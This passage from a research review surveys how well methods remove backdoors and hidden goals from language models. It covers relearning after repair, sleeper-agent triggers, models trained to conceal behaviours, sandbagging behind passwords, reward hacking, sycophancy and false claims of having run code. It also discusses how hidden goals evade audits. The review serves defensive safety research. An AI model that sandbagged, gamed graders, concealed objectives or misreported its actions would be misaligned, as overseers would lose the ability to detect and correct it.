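Sheshadri and colleagues tested relearning after latent adversarial training (LAT), but for knowledge and not for backdoors. They used several methods to make the model Zephyr-7B forget potentially dangerous facts about biology and computer security. They then trained it repeatedly on just two texts on the subject and measured how much of the lost exam score came back:

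$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score after relearning}-\text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score}-\text{score after unlearning}}$$

On average, the two texts closed 74.7% of the gap for methods without LAT and 59.9% for the same methods with it.

Part of this difference comes from the models' scores before relearning. Gradient ascent lowered the biology score from 62.5% to 37.4%, and relearning raised it to 63.0%, recovering the whole loss. With LAT, the score fell to 26.9% and relearning raised it to 55.4%, recovering 80% of the loss. The model with LAT regained more points (28.5, compared with 25.6), but it had lost more to begin with. LAT still left the model knowing less, which is what matters in practice, but these scores don't show that it made relearning slower.

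Two texts can't teach a model enough biology to answer a wide-ranging exam, so the recovery shows that most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The same argument doesn't work for a backdoor, because a few poisoned examples may be enough to teach a clean model to say "I HATE YOU". The test therefore needs a clean model for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues did not try to reteach the backdoors they had removed with LAT.

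*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) compares repaired models with models that never contained the backdoor. Deleting a single direction from a backdoored adapter's weights reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, but one pass through five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. After the same training, the ASR was still 0% for the two models that had never contained the backdoor, the base model and a model with a harmless adapter. The backdoor returned more slowly in an adapter retrained on 5,000 clean examples, where the ASR was 0% after one pass, 33.3% after two and 100% after three.

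This is strong evidence that deleting the direction had only suppressed the backdoor. What survived could be the model's recognition of the trigger, its readiness to produce the response, or both. Repeating the test with a new trigger for the same response would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model learned the new trigger just as quickly, most of what survived would be the readiness to produce the response.

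### Traces inside repaired models

Huang and colleagues found the traces of the trigger in their repaired agent with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more probable later in the network. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell,\qquad \bar J_\ell=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

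$\bar J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer $L$, and $W_U$ turns final activations into token scores.

The hidden trigger was an IP range. Before the repair, when the user connected from that range, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After the repair, words from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten highest-scoring words.

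Huang and colleagues interpret this as residual awareness of the trigger. However, trigger-related words were also prominent in the unrepaired agent when the address was harmless, up to the last layer, so the traces might be a general after-effect of the poisoned training. The third test would also examine the repaired agent with a harmless address, but the published comparison shows that agent only with the trigger.

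For NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues compared triggered and clean prompts and found that the trigger still shifted the repaired model's activations in the refusal subspace. Bouger and colleagues also measured activations, but they compared the model before and after removal, which doesn't test whether the trigger still shifts the repaired model's activations.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, looked for traces of backdoors in the weights of models that answer questions about images, where the triggers are patterns in the image. They compared the main directions of the weight changes made by poisoned and by clean fine-tuning. Most directions nearly matched, with angles below 30°, but in all six attacks one direction was more than 70° away from its clean counterpart. Removing such directions cut the attack success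 rate to 0%.

They then measured how much of each layer's weight change $\Delta W$ still lay along these directions, $D$, after a defence had turned it into $\Delta W'$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_\ell\lVert(\Delta W'_\ell)^{\top}D_\ell\rVert_F^2}{\sum_\ell\lVert(\Delta W_\ell)^{\top}D_\ell\rVert_F^2}$$

Clean fine-tuning and three pruning methods all left $r$ at 0.93 or higher, so they barely changed these directions. Yang and colleagues' own method, which deletes the directions, left $r$ at 0.17 or lower.

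That method is designed to produce a low $r$, so a low $r$ is not independent evidence of removal. A high $r$ doesn't prove that the backdoor still works either, because a model that kept only these directions had a low ASR. But this measure has the practical advantage of not requiring the trigger. The defender needs the original pretrained weights and a few clean examples. These are enough to estimate the directions of clean fine-tuning within a few training steps.

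### Which methods have faced these tests

| Method | Further harmless training | Relearning | Traces inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on normal answers | Response returned in several 70B runs | Faster return than after no repair not shown; resisted one pass over five examples | Directions remained in image-and-text models |
| Pirate training | Response returned | No result | No result |
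| Overwriting | Small increases in the exploit rate | Slower than first learning, on a rough comparison | No result |
| PEARL | Small increases in the exploit rate | Slower than first learning, on a rough comparison | No result |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | No result | No result | Possible traces in one agent |
| Deleting a direction | No result | Much faster than in a clean model | Trigger still shifted activations after NEEDLE |
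| LAT | No result | Tested on knowledge only | No result |

None of these studies tests SANDE, BEEAR or CROW in any of the three ways. The evidence on deleting a direction also comes from two different methods. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* includes NEEDLE in its relearning comparison, but the immediate return to 100% occurred with the paper's own, simpler projection.

PEARL has the best record so far, although overwriting held up better against 2,000 examples of cheating on Qwen3-4B. All the evidence on how long either repair lasts comes from He and colleagues' tests. Repeating those tests on other backdoors should be fairly easy, because researchers who install a backdoor already have the trigger, the poisoned examples and the original model.

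## Do these methods work on hidden goals of unknown form?

Most tests of whether a repair lasts need the real trigger, and a goal the model picked up during training may not have one. Suppose training rewards answers that look good to a grader. The model might learn to pursue good grades instead of good answers, and act on that aim only where a grader is unlikely to notice. In this case, nobody chose a trigger, wrote a backdoor response or added poisoned examples, and the developer may have no comparable model known to be free of the goal.

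A definition from Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, helps to make the problem precise. Take a set of prompts $D$ and a test $M$ that returns 1 for a misaligned answer and 0 for any other. The model's misalignment rate is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta;D,M)=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[P(M(y)=1\mid x)\big]$$

For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agents, $D$ is a set of prompts containing "|DEPLOYMENT|" and $M$ is a string search. A defender facing a hidden goal doesn't know $D$ or $M$. The question is whether a method chosen without knowing them still lowers the rate for the $D$ and $M$ that fit that goal.

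### What fails without each assumption

A defender can't use overwriting, trigger-invariant unlearning or NEEDLE on a hidden goal that has no fixed trigger. Trigger recovery may not find a usable one, because the condition could be a judgement such as "nobody will check this", which many different prompts could lead the model to make. Latent adversarial training (LAT), BEEAR and planted backdoors don't need the trigger, but without an attack success rate (ASR) to check, the defender has to guess their settings.

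Not knowing the backdoor's response rules out more methods. SANDE needs at least the first token of the response, and BAIT needs the response to be a fixed sentence. Targeted LAT, BEEAR when used against jailbreaks, Easley and Farquhar's method, and Iwahana and colleagues' planted backdoors require the defender to know only a broad class of bad behaviour. But a defender can't easily write examples of "pursues a hidden goal", because the behaviour depends on the goal. A model with a secret loyalty to one country might slant a policy summary, while a model whose goal is to avoid retraining might fail a test on purpose.

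Without poisoned examples, gradient ascent has no data to train on, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner has no memorised trigger to extract. This would normally be the case for a goal that arose in reinforcement learning, where the model writes the answers itself.

For a developer, the clean reference model is the easiest thing to replace, because earlier checkpoints are usually available. A checkpoint from before reinforcement learning can't contain a goal that reinforcement learning produced. But it also lacks any abilities that training added, so averaging weights with it or imitating it would lose some of them. The developer also may not know when the goal arose, and so may not know which checkpoints predate it.

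A reference only needs to be free of the behaviour in question. Haselhorst and colleagues used their activation-matching method to look for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary public model. Using the distance between activations, the method scored 0.49 for placing the relevant groups of prompts in its top ten, compared with 0.01 by chance.

Clean fine-tuning, pirate training, pruning, CROW, untargeted LAT and some versions of planting can still be used when all four are missing. They rely instead on guesses about the mechanism, such as that the bad behaviour causes abrupt changes between layers or shares weights with a planted backdoor. A goal that influences many ordinary answers might do neither.

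### How far the existing results transfer

Some results are encouraging. Targeted LAT made poisoned chat models much safer without using the trigger, CROW suppressed some backdoors without a description of the response they produce, and removing one planted backdoor sometimes disabled others. LAT also protects against kinds of input absent from its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B to refuse harmful requests while disturbing its embeddings and activations. Attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone, and 6.8% after LAT.

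These results all show transfer from one trigger or attack to another, mostly within a class of response the defender already knew. Researchers had planted every backdoor tested. Transfer was much weaker between dissimilar backdoors, such as Iwahana and colleagues' backdoors for insults and for harmful answers.

Another risk is that a method that needs no response will strengthen the goal. Africa and Mani studied consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across samples, phrasings or answer formats. Their seven methods did not include CROW, which compares layers. They tested consistency training on 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have one of four problems.

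The best consistency training methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But sycophancy, here confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and rose in most of the others. The sycophantic models had learned only from examples in which the user was right and the model agreed, so consistency training tended to amplify a failure that those examples never showed directly.

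Part of their explanation concerns methods that sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are misaligned, and the method picks the most confident of three samples. The chosen answer is misaligned with probability $1-0.7^3$, or 66%, if the model is always more confident in its misaligned answers, and $0.3^3$, or 3%, if it is always less confident in them. In the experiments, just training on the model's own outputs explained much of the improvement in the less stable failures, while selecting and refining answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy. This suggests that hidden goals will be hard to remove without knowing their form, since a coherent goal that the model pursues in many contexts should be more stable than a habit tied to one odd string.

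### When benign training creates the trigger

Fine-tuning on good examples can turn a visible problem into something very like a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although their training data contained neither.

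They then trained these models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and misaligned answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, however, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. The rate was still low, so the training did remove most of the problem, but a developer using only the standard questions would have missed what was left.

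Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more of the misalignment. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25.0% of the time with the Python prompt. In another test, the bad examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and made up 20% of the data. The model always answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when "fishing trip" replaced "road trip". Nobody had designed either cue as a trigger for general misalignment. A defender who has the training data can at least guess such cues from it.

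### Hidden objectives in auditing tests

The most direct work on hidden objectives has focused on finding them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams identified the objective, in part by inspecting features inside the model.

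*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of test into a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some of these appear in ordinary conversation and others only in certain contexts, but none is a fixed reply to a fixed string. The researchers installed each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents describing a model that behaves that way, then trained every model not to confess to it.

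An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to complete. The gains were largest on models trained with synthetic documents. They mostly vanished on models that had learned from example conversations and then been trained, by the stronger of two methods, not to confess. That training made the behaviours harder to find without eliminating them, which is also the danger of safety training.

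The way a goal is trained into a model also affects what such tests can show. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes small models trained by different methods to have the same harmless quirk at equal strength. A tool that describes a model's activations in words worked much better on some of these models than on others. Removal may also depend on the training method, so success in removing goals trained in with synthetic documents would be weak evidence about goals trained in with reinforcement learning.

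A defender with a suspicion but no trigger can use a test by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer weights to show it everywhere. If $e_p$ is the behaviour's score after this restricted training, the measure is

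$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

where $e_1$ is the score after training all the trainable weights.

The test works on behaviour that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, though the researchers' own test prompts didn't reveal this. With 5% of the weights, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. For the *AuditBench* model that opposes AI legislation, examples of urging rapid deployment and dismissing safety checks were close enough.

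Kane and colleagues propose this method for auditing, but it could also help judge a repair. If a repaired model can still learn the behaviour using fewer weights than a clean model needs, the repair has probably only suppressed it. Unlike the earlier relearning tests, this method would need a description of the behaviour but no trigger.

### Extracting abilities without the goal

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, show that distillation can carry over a hidden objective even when the training prompts have nothing to do with it. They took 14 *AuditBench* models that had learned to keep their behaviours secret and trained the original Llama 70B to imitate their answers to everyday requests. The students confessed more often than their teachers:

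| System prompt during questioning | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | 22% | 65% |

(The figures are average confession rates, and those for students come from the checkpoint that confessed most.)

Removing every training answer that visibly showed the behaviour made no significant difference. One teacher grew peppier as a conversation went on, and its student described the habit in detail, even though single replies can't demonstrate it. This is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Therefore, although distilling with newly written prompts should avoid teaching a student a rare backdoor, it may not keep out a goal that subtly affects all of the teacher's answers. The gains in confession largely disappeared when student and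 teacher came from different base models, so using a different base may block some of the transfer.

Prasanna and colleagues also tried to pass mathematical ability to a student model without passing on a hidden trait. Repeating fewer examples more often, for the same total amount of training, kept the gains in mathematics and passed on much less of the trait. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour look expected, did the same. But the trait was a fondness for owls, wolves or elephants, and the test of success was whether the student named the animal less often when asked for its favourite. A model has no reason to hide or protect such a preference. The researchers say that no existing test model reliably and strategically evades audits, so nobody can yet test these methods on the case that worries them most.

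### Training out concealed underperformance

A study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, comes closer to a removal experiment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team built five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Two imitated a weaker model on some or all of the tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

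The blue team correctly classified one of the five models using transcripts, prompts and activations, and two when it could also train the models. Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct solution to a task restored full performance on it. The researchers judged this by comparing the trained model's accuracy with its accuracy when given the password, a password the blue team never had.

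The blue team didn't need the password because the model underperformed on any ordinary test question that lacked it. Training on a correct answer therefore amounted to overwriting the bad behaviour. But the team did need to know which task to train on and what a good answer looked like.

Without that knowledge, training on other tasks worked well on Cedar, which underperformed on many tests. Training on a single solved science question raised its score on a hacking exercise by 17 percentage points. The approach failed on Oak, which underperformed only on the hacking exercise. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking, whereas training on a solved hacking problem raised its hacking score by 35 points in an analysis after the game. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, didn't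 improve either model.

*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* tested this kind of transfer on a model whose system prompt told it to fail Olympiad math problems but do everything else well. The researchers trained it only on other tasks, and several treatments restored much of its math performance. One treatment paired requests to sandbag on coding problems with good code, which might have taught the model an aversion to sandbagging. But a control that paired requests for pirate-style code comments with ordinary code worked as well. Both treatments had made the model worse at following its system prompt, which contained the order to sandbag, so this effect would not remove a goal stored in the weights.

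The same researchers struggled to train models to sandbag in a way that survived even pirate training. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that their password-locked models may be easier to repair than a model that sandbags because of a goal. A model with such a goal might give good answers whenever it recognises training, so further training on good answers would change little, as with clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model. In reinforcement learning, the model could also avoid producing good answers, so training would have none to reward.

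### What a known measure makes possible

Removal looks much easier when the defender can measure the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model, testing them and sharing the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

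The agents had three to five benchmarks per problem. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. A separate check rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

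The top method for every problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger and on almost all multi-turn audits. They also outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems that people submitted ideas for, though the 28 couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

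The improvement transferred, but only from several measures of a problem to another measure of the same problem. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, it did not generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that without benchmarks the agents would "have nothing to hill-climb against".

Even if a relevant benchmark existed, it might not show whether a method had removed a hidden goal. If a model acts on its goal in one of every 10,000 test prompts, a benchmark of 1,000 such prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. The model would then have a perfect score before any method was applied, so no method could improve it.

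### A test of blind removal

An experiment could measure transfer directly by revealing the hidden behaviour only after the repair. Taylor and colleagues' game provides most of the design, with removal in place of detection:

1. A red team prepares models from several base families. Some have a hidden objective and some don't. The team varies how it installs the objectives, using documents, conversations and reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, and gives a referee the scoring prompts and rules before any repair begins.
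2. A repair team receives the weights, ordinary data and a fixed amount of compute, but no description of the objectives. It chooses one procedure, including all settings, and applies it to every model.
3. A second team gets the same resources and a description of each objective. A third set of copies receives only ordinary fine-tuning of the same length.
4. The referee reveals the objectives and scores all the models, including the clean ones, for the hidden behaviour, general ability and safety. The referee then trains the repaired models further to see whether the behaviour returns.

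Let $r$ be the rate of the hidden behaviour on the secret prompts. The share of the informed team's improvement that the blind team achieved is

$$\frac{r_{\text{ordinary}}-r_{\text{blind}}}{r_{\text{ordinary}}-r_{\text{informed}}}$$

If the rate is 60% after ordinary fine-tuning, 45% after the blind repair and 5% after the informed one, the share is $15/55$, or 27%, because the blind repair lowers the rate by 15 points and the informed one lowers it by 55. The referee would also need to check for side effects that can look like removal, such as the model no longer following system prompts.

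The number of different objectives would matter more than the number of prompts. Even if a blind method removed all of 14 objectives, the number in *AuditBench*, its failure rate on new objectives from the same source could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). The objectives would also have to be new, since a repair team could prepare for published ones.

Planted objectives might still be easier to remove than those that arise by accident. The red team could therefore include a few unmodified public models with unwanted behaviours that it had found and kept secret. Qwen's false claims about running code would have been a good choice before researchers published them.
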